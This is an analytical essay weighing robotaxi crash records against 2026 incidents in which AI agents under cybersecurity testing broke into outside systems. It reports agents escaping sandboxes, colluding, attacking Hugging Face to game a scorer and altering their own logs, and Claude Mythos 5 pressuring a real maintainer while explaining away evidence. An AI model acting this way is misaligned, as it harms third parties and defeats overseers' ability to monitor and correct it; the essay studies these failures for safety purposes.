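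Snow was missing from Waymo's sample because of where its cars had driven. Snow tests competence, so missing conditions aren't peculiar to alignment, and Waymo can fill this gap by driving in Denver. Other conditions are missing because of what a robotaxi is. No Waymo car has ever had the means to switch off its own monitoring or to stop Waymo's engineers from retraining it. The 271 million miles driven are therefore no reason to revise an estimate of how likely the software would be to use such an opportunity, and more miles of the same kind wouldn't be either. Only other kinds of evidence, such as knowledge of how the software was trained, could change that estimate. A test car also reveals little about how the software would behave unobserved, because the test is itself observed.

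### Wrong objectives that the record would reveal

Waymo's crash record is evidence about alignment as well as competence. The cars act on their objectives throughout every trip, so if those objectives were badly wrong about something that comes up daily, such as how much risk to take at a junction to save time, the effect would appear in the crash statistics. A fault that caused one injury crash per million miles would have produced about 271 by now, more than Waymo's total from all causes. The statistics rule out such a fault equally well whether it lies in perception, in a written penalty or in a goal the software picked up in training, although they can't distinguish between these causes.

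The details of individual crashes are better evidence about priorities than the totals are. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those cases the Waymo was stopped at a light or stop sign. The review found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might plausibly share the blame. That Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, but it may have been going too fast for a street full of children at drop-off time.

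Nearly all of Waymo's other apparent mistakes came from too much caution. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made the cars less likely to move after a collision because of the Cruise dragging incident in San Francisco. If so, a rule that would have prevented the dragging made things worse in Scottsdale. That looks like a priority error, although software that could detect the foot might have handled both cases.

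Koopman suggests that if companies count only the crashes that are their cars' fault, machine learning may get better at avoiding blame without reducing harm. A car that brakes suddenly whenever it is unsure will rarely hit anyone, but other drivers will keep running into it, and the law will usually blame them. This would be reward hacking. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which helps to expose it.

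Waymo's record is less reassuring on being hit from behind than on other kinds of crash. Human drivers would have been in 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and in the front car in roughly half of them, or about 85. Waymo's cars were in 88, and were almost certainly in front in most of them, since they so rarely hit anyone from behind. So people may run into the back of a Waymo, with injuries, about as often as they run into the back of each other's cars. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a 40 per cent lower rate, but the margin of error just includes no difference. Waymo's cars therefore probably aren't provoking an unusual number of these crashes, but they haven't reduced them as they have nearly every other kind.

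Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some harm that its cars contribute to. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto Highway 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo doesn't count crashes like this one, in which nothing touches its car, because police records do the same for human drivers. This makes the comparison fair, but it omits the kind of harm that a badly placed stop causes. The comparison also leaves out illegal manoeuvres that don't end in a collision. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes dozens of times, and by the company's account none of these incidents added a crash to its statistics.

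## AI agents that broke into outside computer systems during tests

When a Waymo car drives into a coned-off lane, it may have failed to recognise the cones. Lack of skill is a much less plausible explanation for why several AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026, because the break-ins took expert skill. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. The agents were being tested on their ability to attack software, and the organisations they broke into had nothing to do with the tests.

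### Cheating on a test with impossible tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. Some tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before the incident.

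OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many agents got around both restrictions, shared their findings on an improvised message board, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had built the model behind most of this for internal research and did not plan to release it.

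Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

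Most of these agents had already produced their flags by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program checked only the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents therefore lacked a fact about the scorer. If they had known it, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but they would also have cheated successfully, days earlier. A better understanding of the scorer would have hidden their willingness to cheat without correcting it, just as sharper sensors would have hidden a badly set penalty in the hypothetical crash with the box of floor tiles.

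OpenAI concluded that its models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." It names reward hacking as a primary cause and illustrates it with the same boat-racing game that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. In one of the training runs that produced the main model, elaborate cheating became more frequent and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the attack. The driving programs that exploited gaps in their scoring had learned in much the same way, but they could only steer, accelerate and brake.

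### Were the instructions at fault?

Some security experts saw no misalignment in this. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said the model was doing what it was asked, and the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward said much the same. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, quoted in SmartBrief's *Escape from AI*, wrote that nobody had told the model to attack Hugging Face, but that doing so was "the most effective path to the goal we set." On this view, the attack was a specification error. OpenAI asked for passing scores without ruling out breaking into other systems, and the agent took the request literally.

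Others called it misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes it as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its makers did not intend.

Neither side thinks the models failed for lack of skill, and Narayanan and Kapoor count a badly specified objective as misalignment too. The two sides disagree about whether the fault lay in what people had written down or in what the models had learned, which are the last two rows of the table of faults.

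The evidence favours the learned goal. The published version of ExploitGym's instructions names the target and the weakness to use, and rules out success by an unrelated route. OpenAI may have changed the wording, but the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, suggest that they understood the limits. One agent wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF," meaning Hugging Face. It paused, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

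Wijk and colleagues found that this was typical. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought research into cheating would be useful to the group and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent soon took part. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical."

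One strong piece of evidence supports Stamos and Woodward. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, so these greatly affected whether the model acted on whatever goal it had learned. But a company that hires a person to test its security doesn't normally have to tell them not to break into other companies' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had its own incident that month, had made a similar assumption. It told Cyber Daily that it had not previously been clear whether models with alignment training needed an explicit instruction not to deceive people.

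In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents found their own way out, that accidents connected tests by Anthropic and Meta to the internet, and that the AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring any of these tests. The lack of monitoring explains how the models could do harm but not why they tried to. Similarly, the Tempe operator's inattention explains why nobody braked in time but not why the software failed to brake.

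### Experiments to tell the explanations apart

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes going beyond reading the agents' notes by varying the situation. It sets out five questions to answer with unrestricted access to the model.

The first question is whether the model knew that OpenAI did not want it to attack Hugging Face. Researchers could test this by telling the model that they would follow its progress closely. If it then misbehaved less, it probably knew, and it would be less plausible that it had been innocently following instructions. If it misbehaved just as much, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model that thinks an attack is allowed and one that doesn't care whether it is allowed would both carry on. Even a drop would be slightly ambiguous, since mentioning observers might make the model think harder about what the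 rules were.

The second experiment would test how far the model would go to claim success. Researchers would put it in charge of beds at a simulated hospital, tell it to maintain a set occupancy rate, and see whether it would let someone die to do so. In the third, they would train the model on made-up documents about a new law under which hacking an outside company leads to an investigation of the model and possibly its deletion. If the model still attacked, the consequences for itself evidently had little influence on its behavior.

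The fourth question is what drives the model. Researchers would implant the belief that one action earns a reward from the grader and another gets the model deployed. If the model consistently chose the reward, it would be pursuing its score. If it gave up the reward to be deployed, it would have a goal beyond the test. That isn't necessarily bad, but it is a precondition for some of the worst goals a model could have. The remaining question is whether the model would sabotage OpenAI's safety research.

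These experiments distinguish between different wrong goals, as well as between a wrong goal and a wrong instruction. The results could matter a great deal, because a model that pursues high scores is easier to control than one that pursues deployment. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied were interested in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records were successfully altered in some small way. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. This focus on the scorer suggests that the agents were pursuing high scores rather than deployment.

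### Giving a model the facts and running it again

The second of the three questions is whether a system would have acted as intended if it had been given the missing facts. Investigators usually infer the answer for cars from the design, as Exponent did for the Cruise robotaxi, but researchers can test a language model directly by supplying the facts and restarting the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

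In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 an exercise that required it to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, a real person. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

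Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it actually believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, the failure would look like one of competence, because the model would have thought its target was legitimate.

To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to just before the model submitted its code. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.

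In some runs, the model then resumed its task from an edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated realistic responses to its actions. In others, the researchers gave it the same summary and asked directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise. Any difference between the model's answers and its behaviour therefore could not come from a difference in what it had been told.

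After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. So the answer to the second question is no, at least in this situation.

The researchers also added a section that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, or 12 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent, but the instruction clearly worked where the 16 facts had not. Mythos 5 mostly followed people's wishes when they explicitly prohibited an attack, but it didn't infer a prohibition from the fact that it was about to harm a stranger.

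This result could reflect forgetfulness, which is a competence problem, but forgetfulness doesn't explain the direction of the model's mistakes. People forget things during a hard task that they would remember if asked, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult work. However, the researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. A model that was simply bad at weighing evidence should sometimes have erred in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

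AISI's researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive was to complete the task, though they say their evidence about the cause is indirect.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, not just Mythos 5, frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that suspected this could attack without expecting to hurt anyone. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it suspected this too often.

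### What more skill would do

AISI's researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to measure how common such attacks were. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the reasons the models gave when they stopped before trying.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
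| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column helps answer the third question, whether more skill at the same objective would reduce the harm. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not get any further or expected not to. With more skill and the same aims, it would probably have attacked more often, as premise 3 predicts. In Tempe, by contrast, more skilful software would have braked for Elaine Herzberg.

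More capable models do not always behave worse, though. Mythos 5.1 came after Mythos 5 and almost never tried to deliver an attack. In an earlier analysis of cheating in its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that every model cheated some of the time, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. It concluded that cheating depends substantially on training, not just capability. A new model differs from its predecessor in training as well as skill, and better training can correct a bad goal that greater skill would only help the model pursue.

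It is hard to be sure that this is what happened at Anthropic, because its newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may behave better in general, or only when they think somebody is checking. Nobody has much reason to worry about that difference with robotaxis.

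### Four intrusions by Anthropic's models

Anthropic examined four other intrusions in an assessment it published in September 2026. They happened during exercises that an outside partner had built. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that description after a longer investigation and now identifies two faults. The models discounted evidence that they were on the real internet, and they recklessly kept trying to complete the exercise even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. These cases look less serious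 in all three respects than OpenAI's, where hundreds of agents worked together and some tried to falsify their records.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the first three cases with altered evidence, and the results differed by model. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Making it clearer that the library was real had little effect on the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In AISI's replay, 16 additions were not enough, which suggests even greater resistance to evidence, but the situations and edits were different.

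An internal research model stopped its attack without being told to after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic reran the episode, the model continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The first run is therefore weak evidence that the model's only problem was not knowing that the target was real.

Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to a competence failure. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake resembles the one in Christiano's apples example, though with far more potential for damage. Opus 4.7 was still careless, because it almost never checked its assumption.

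Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5 had the skill to avoid its mistake. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to interpret these results as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been while trying to complete the exercise.

### Systematic errors and scattered ones

In most of these cases, the errors leaned towards finishing the task. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 paper by Hägele, Gema and colleagues, presents evidence that the failures of capable models often have no consistent direction. The paper mainly examines whether such models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal.

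The paper answers this by running a model on the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right one. Variance measures how widely the outcomes scatter around their own average. With squared errors, the two parts add up:

average error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ average error

Three invented cars that should all stop exactly at a white line show how this works.

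| Where the car stops | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 metres past the line | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time 3 metres short, half the time 3 metres past | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Half the time on the line, half the time 6 metres past | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

The first car behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong place, while the second aims at the right place on average but doesn't reliably reach it.

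Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to tasks including science questions, programming and questions about safety. For every task and leading model they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones, and in several settings they were less coherent than smaller models. The paper predicts that AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

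Parts of the Hugging Face attack fit that prediction. The agents mainly responsible had reasoned at great length. OpenAI found that they obstructed each other's work, some lost track of their tasks, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. A large group of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If training cuts the squared bias from 9 to 1 and the variance from 9 to 4, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though both kinds of error have fallen. A high figure therefore doesn't mean a model has become more erratic.

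Bias also doesn't always indicate a wrong goal. A car that always stops 3 metres past the line may have a badly calibrated sensor. Uber's software made a systematic error of competence by treating every unknown object as stationary. Many of the paper's tasks are also too simple to reveal a goal, since a wrong answer to a chemistry question doesn't serve one.

The measure is least informative about rare but serious acts. An attack counts as 1 and restraint, the right outcome, counts as 0, and p is the probability that the model attacks.

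bias² = p²

variance = p × (1 − p)

average error = p² + p × (1 − p) = p

incoherence = p × (1 − p) ÷ p = 1 − p

When Mythos 5 attacked in every run of AISI's replay, its incoherence was therefore 0. When the summary told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, and its incoherence was 0.88. In at least one of those three runs, the model planned how to disguise its code, even though a score of 0.88 seems to describe a model that fails more or less at random. By this measure, any rare failure is mostly incoherent, even if the model acts purposefully when it fails.

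Scattered errors are usually easier to reduce than consistent ones. Averaging the answers of several independent copies of a model reduces the variance but not the bias. This works for estimates and for decisions that can wait for a vote. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that refused to join the attack could not undo the actions of those that went ahead.

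## What the cases share and whether the argument follows

The three questions apply equally to cars that misread a street and to AI agents that broke into servers. In this table, "intended" means what the developer wanted, including what it realized it wanted only after seeing the result.

| Case | Did it have the facts? | With the facts, would it have acted as intended? | Would more skill at the same objective reduce the harm? |
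|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: predicting the pedestrian's path | No | Very probably | Yes |
| Uber: holding back the brakes | Yes | No | No |
| Cruise: the dragging | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waymo: school buses, autumn 2025 | Partly | Usually | Usually, but not if the car really is in the way |
| Waymo: school bus, wrong remote answer | No | Presumably | Yes |
| Waymo: floodwater | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
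| Waymo: Phoenix ramp closures | No | Probably | Yes |
| Waymo: Bay Area work zones, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Waymo: closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| Waymo: police hand signals | No, once the officer was hidden | Probably | Yes |
| Tesla: rolling stops | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulated cars kept on the ramp | Yes | No | No, it added to the harm |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | All but how the scorer worked | No | Perhaps less hacking, but more successful cheating |
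| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | It had evidence but explained it away | No | No, it would probably add to the harm |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | More often | Probably |

### How much of the harm came from incompetence

Six of the eleven road failures resulted from wrong information: Uber's prediction, the Cruise dragging, the wrong remote answer, the Phoenix ramps, the autumn lane closures and the hand signals. Premise 1 describes these well. Uber's braking rule was a priority error, and the school bus fault was partly one too. Tesla chose to have its cars make rolling stops. Waymo hasn't published enough for anyone to classify the floodwater or Bay Area work zone failures.

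The count includes only failures that attracted investigators or regulators, and it includes Tempe twice because two different faults contributed to it. Six out of eleven is therefore not an estimate of how often robotaxis fail through incompetence. Even complete records wouldn't give a single percentage, because a false belief and a bad ranking can both be necessary for the same violation.

Suppose that in a million encounters with stopped school buses, a robotaxi calculates that it is in the way 51 times, and is wrong in 50 of them. A bad ranking sends it past the stop arm each time. Poor prediction then caused 98 per cent of the violations and the bad ranking caused all of them, since perfect prediction would have prevented 50 and the right ranking all 51. If Waymo had improved only the prediction, the violations would have nearly vanished while the bad ranking remained, and the episode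 would have looked like excellent evidence for premise 1.

A supporter could fall back on the narrower claim that no documented road failure shows a learned goal that differs from the written one. That is correct as far as the public evidence goes, although Waymo's school bus ranking could still turn out to be an example.

### Dividing the definition from the optimisation

This sorting mostly follows Christiano in separating what a system is trying to do from how well it does it. Some commenters on Christiano's 2018 post liked that division because it isolates the part they considered urgent. An AI that is trying to help can still make mistakes, but they thought those mistakes were much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Getting an AI to try to help also seemed achievable to them, since one person can sincerely try to help another even though nobody can write down the best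 possible behaviour for someone else's goals.

Others objected that motive and competence can't be cleanly separated. One critic preferred to separate defining the objective from optimising it. Researchers would work out what the system should aim for, and separately build a system that reliably achieves whatever aim it is given. They could then combine a better objective with a better optimiser. Motive and competence are harder to combine, because if researchers get a well-motivated AI by having it imitate a helpful person, they have no obvious way to make it more capable while keeping the motive intact.

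The critic imagined giving such an imitation access to a superintelligent oracle. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the oracle destroys the world while answering it. A defender of Christiano's division called this incompetence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw that result. The critic replied that once the oracle started working, the whole system was no longer trying to do what anybody wanted. The defender granted that the combination might not have a single motive at all, but doubted that the other division handled the case any better. Christiano answered that such a system is aligned in some situations and not in others.

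Robotaxis are also combinations of parts, including the car and the remote agents who assist it. When a remote agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a loading school bus, no part of the system was aiming to do that, so looking for the car's motive doesn't help explain the error.

Another critic raised the case of an AI that infers people's wishes from their behaviour. If it starts with bad assumptions about how people behave, it may infer an entirely wrong objective. It is then hard to say whether it is mistaken about what people want or is optimising something unrelated. The same difficulty arises with a driving program that learns from recordings to follow the car in front, even through a red light.

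Under the critics' division, many of the verdicts change:

| Case | Motive or competence? | Definition or optimisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's prediction, Cruise's dragging, the wrong remote answer, the Phoenix ramps, the autumn closures, the hand signals | Competence | Optimisation |
| Uber's braking rule | Unclear, because the rule could count as a mistaken belief about what engineers want | Definition |
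| Waymo's school bus ranking | Unclear, for the same reason | Definition if people wrote it, optimisation if training produced it |
| Waymo's floodwater and Bay Area work zones | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tesla's rolling stops | No failure by Tesla's standard | No failure by Tesla's standard, definition by NHTSA's |
| Simulated cars kept on the ramp | Motive | Definition |
| The game agent that ignored the coin | Motive | Optimisation |
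| OpenAI's agents | Motive | Definition where training rewarded cheating, otherwise optimisation |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mostly motive | Unknown without its training rewards |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mostly competence | Mostly optimisation |

For cars, this is an improvement. It settles the case of Uber's braking rule and would settle the school bus case if Waymo disclosed where the ranking came from. If people wrote the ranking, both cases count against premise 1.

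Dividing failures into those of definition and those of optimisation puts the coin agent's learned goal in the same category as a misread road, because the agent's reward was correct. Anyone who adopts this division can no longer say that robotaxis and dangerous AI would fail in different ways. Some robotaxi failures would be failures of definition, and some of the failures that alignment researchers fear most would be failures of optimisation, like most road failures.

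Christiano had a good reason to resist the change. He thought the AI systems that people are likely to build would fall outside the critics' framework, because their makers won't write an objective and hand it to a separate optimiser. A planner that adds up penalties and picks the path with the lowest total fits the framework, but a trained model that proposes trajectories fits it only loosely, since the objective it ends up with depends on the training as well as on the reward.

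The two camps also disagreed about how much damage small errors do. A supporter of Christiano's division worried that even a slight mistake in an objective could lead to terrible results, because a strong optimiser would exploit the difference between what people wrote and what they meant. The experiments by Pan and colleagues give this worry mixed support, since only some of their flawed rewards did harm.

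### Proving reliability in lesser tasks

The argument's other step is that, given the nature of robotaxi failures, Waymo's record is little evidence about alignment. This step would fail if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that organisations give a system control over important decisions only after it has worked reliably in less important ones, and that a system that takes its instructions too literally will fail those earlier tests.

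Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. On this view, a long record of sensible driving is evidence about alignment, because a system with a crudely wrong objective could not have built up such a record.

Self-driving cars are one of their main examples of this process. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for the next improvement. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. Cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

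Narayanan and Kapoor also think careless companies lose commercially. They compare Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, with Cruise, Tesla and Uber, and conclude that safety helped to cause commercial success. Four companies are too few to establish that, and Waymo also had an early start and Google's backing. But regulators suspended Cruise's permits after the dragging, so at least one company did lose by being careless. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that this mechanism works better in some industries than in others. People can usually trace a crash to a product, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds have done.

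The argument's weakness is that an over-literal system is the easiest kind to detect. A robot might walk to the store and pay because paying is part of its goal, or because it predicts that its owners would shut it down for stealing. Both robots pass the test, and the second becomes more likely to pass as its predictions improve. A lack of understanding does not explain why Mythos 5 took its instructions too literally, since it could state that its attack would harm a real person and still continue.

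Narayanan and Kapoor do address deception in the essay, calling it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that progress in AI improves both deception and its detection, and that developers have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals. AISI's replay gives this some support because it exposed the mismatch in Mythos 5, though only through an experiment designed for the purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that engineers will solve deception, but the evidence would still have to come from experiments like that one rather than from a clean record in lesser tasks.

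They expect agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because the agents got in despite wasting a great deal of effort.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further observation could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers give a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements show its path. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that the uncertainty is more like that about nuclear war, which nobody can resolve in advance by measurement. It also argues that slow adoption of a technology is evidence about institutions, not about the technology.

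If the reply is right about nuclear war, no track record will ever be conclusive. If the asteroid is the better comparison, what people measure still matters, and robotaxi mileage measures only driving.

### OpenAI's case for learning from each release

OpenAI also wants to learn about safety from systems in use, so it releases AI systems in stages and corrects them based on what it learns at each stage, a policy called iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ones. The company therefore treated its early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify, and at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and argues that learning from the current one is the way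 to make the next one safe.

The company itself limits this claim, writing that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. That caution should apply even more to lessons from cars, because successive language models at least have similar training and abilities, whereas a Waymo car is trained differently and has far fewer ways to act.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, whose author does not speak for the whole institute. The response objects that "continuous" progress, which forecasters use to mean progress that follows the existing trend, need not be slow. OpenAI itself expects AI to change the world more than the centuries since 1500 have, starting within a few years, so there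 could be little time to learn from each system.

The reply's main objection is that some experiments are not worth running. If superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that, instead of building it to find out. The reply denies that waiting would be unscientific, because people can reason from evidence they already have. For example, many large animals died out around the time humans reached their regions. This is reasonable evidence that a big advantage in intelligence is dangerous to those without it, but it is little help in estimating how likely a trained system is to have harmful goals.

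MIRI also criticises OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help to align its successors. An AI capable enough to solve alignment may also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of capability are. MIRI therefore argues that developers should have to show that a system won't kill everyone before they build it.

Robotaxi companies have faced a lighter burden. California requires them to hold permits, but it barred Waymo from freeways only after the cars had repeatedly entered closed lanes. Waiting until then was tolerable because Waymo's failures left the state time to impose a ban.

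### When lessons from one system apply to the next

Learning from failures works when people notice the failures, they survive them, and the system behaves in use much as it did in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and OpenAI's policy both depend on all three conditions, and MIRI's reply is strongest where those conditions don't hold.

Most robotaxi failures are easy to notice. A crash happens at a specific time and place, and the car's cameras usually record it. People are more likely to overlook traffic violations and near misses. The AI agents' break-ins also left detailed records, mainly because the agents wrote out their reasoning, although some agents altered those records.

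Failures that nobody notices are a problem because they don't get corrected. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which 90 cause visible failures and 10 cause hidden ones. Each release removes half of the remaining visible faults but leaves all 10 hidden ones in place.

| Releases | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 47% |
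| 5 | 3 | 10 | 78% |

After five releases, visible faults have fallen by 97 per cent, but total faults have fallen by only 87 per cent. The system is safer, as OpenAI would predict, but the developer sees a larger improvement than has actually occurred, and further releases won't correct most of the remaining faults. This applies to cars as well, but it matters much more for a system that can conceal what it does.

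Society can survive robotaxi failures, though the people involved sometimes do not. After a fatal crash, engineers can still study what happened and regulators can still take the cars off the road. Narayanan and Kapoor's process also depends on each increase in a system's responsibilities being small enough that a failure at the new level is bearable. Robotaxis met this condition by expanding gradually over two decades.

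AI agents can cause harm before a staged release begins. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI's risks as arising primarily from deployment rather than development. But a staged release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened during a test. Hugging Face survived and OpenAI learned from the incident, so trial and error still worked in that respect.

MIRI's objection concerns failures that nobody survives. Developers can't learn from such a failure, and nobody would be left to see it in a track record, so its absence from the record is not reassuring. The objection matters only if the next systems could plausibly cause a failure of that size. The crashes and break-ins don't show that they could, but can't rule it out either.

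Tests predict fairly well how self-driving cars will perform in use, but there are gaps. Qwen-Drive drove much better in one version of a simulator than in another, and Waymo ran its own safety checks before releasing the software that drove past stopped school buses. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example from medicine, a sepsis prediction tool built by the health software company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that hospitals would not have when they needed the prediction.

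Those gaps were accidents, and engineers can narrow them by making tests more realistic. A car that handles snow badly will do so whether or not an examiner is on board, but a language model that recognises a test might behave better until the test ends. Anthropic's newer models often suspected they were being tested. A more realistic test might then only make a model's good behaviour harder to interpret. The problem could also grow as models become more capable. MIRI quotes OpenAI's earlier warning that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.

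Cars meet the three conditions well enough for Waymo's past record to be a useful guide to its next software release, but nothing in that record shows that a different AI system would meet them. The argument's conclusion is therefore mostly right, though not because of premise 1. If every robotaxi failure had been a priority error that Waymo found and fixed, the record would still be weak evidence about a system that could hide its failures or recognise its tests. But lessons about correcting objectives could carry over to any system that does meet the conditions, even if most robotaxi failures were failures of competence.

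### What works against either kind of failure

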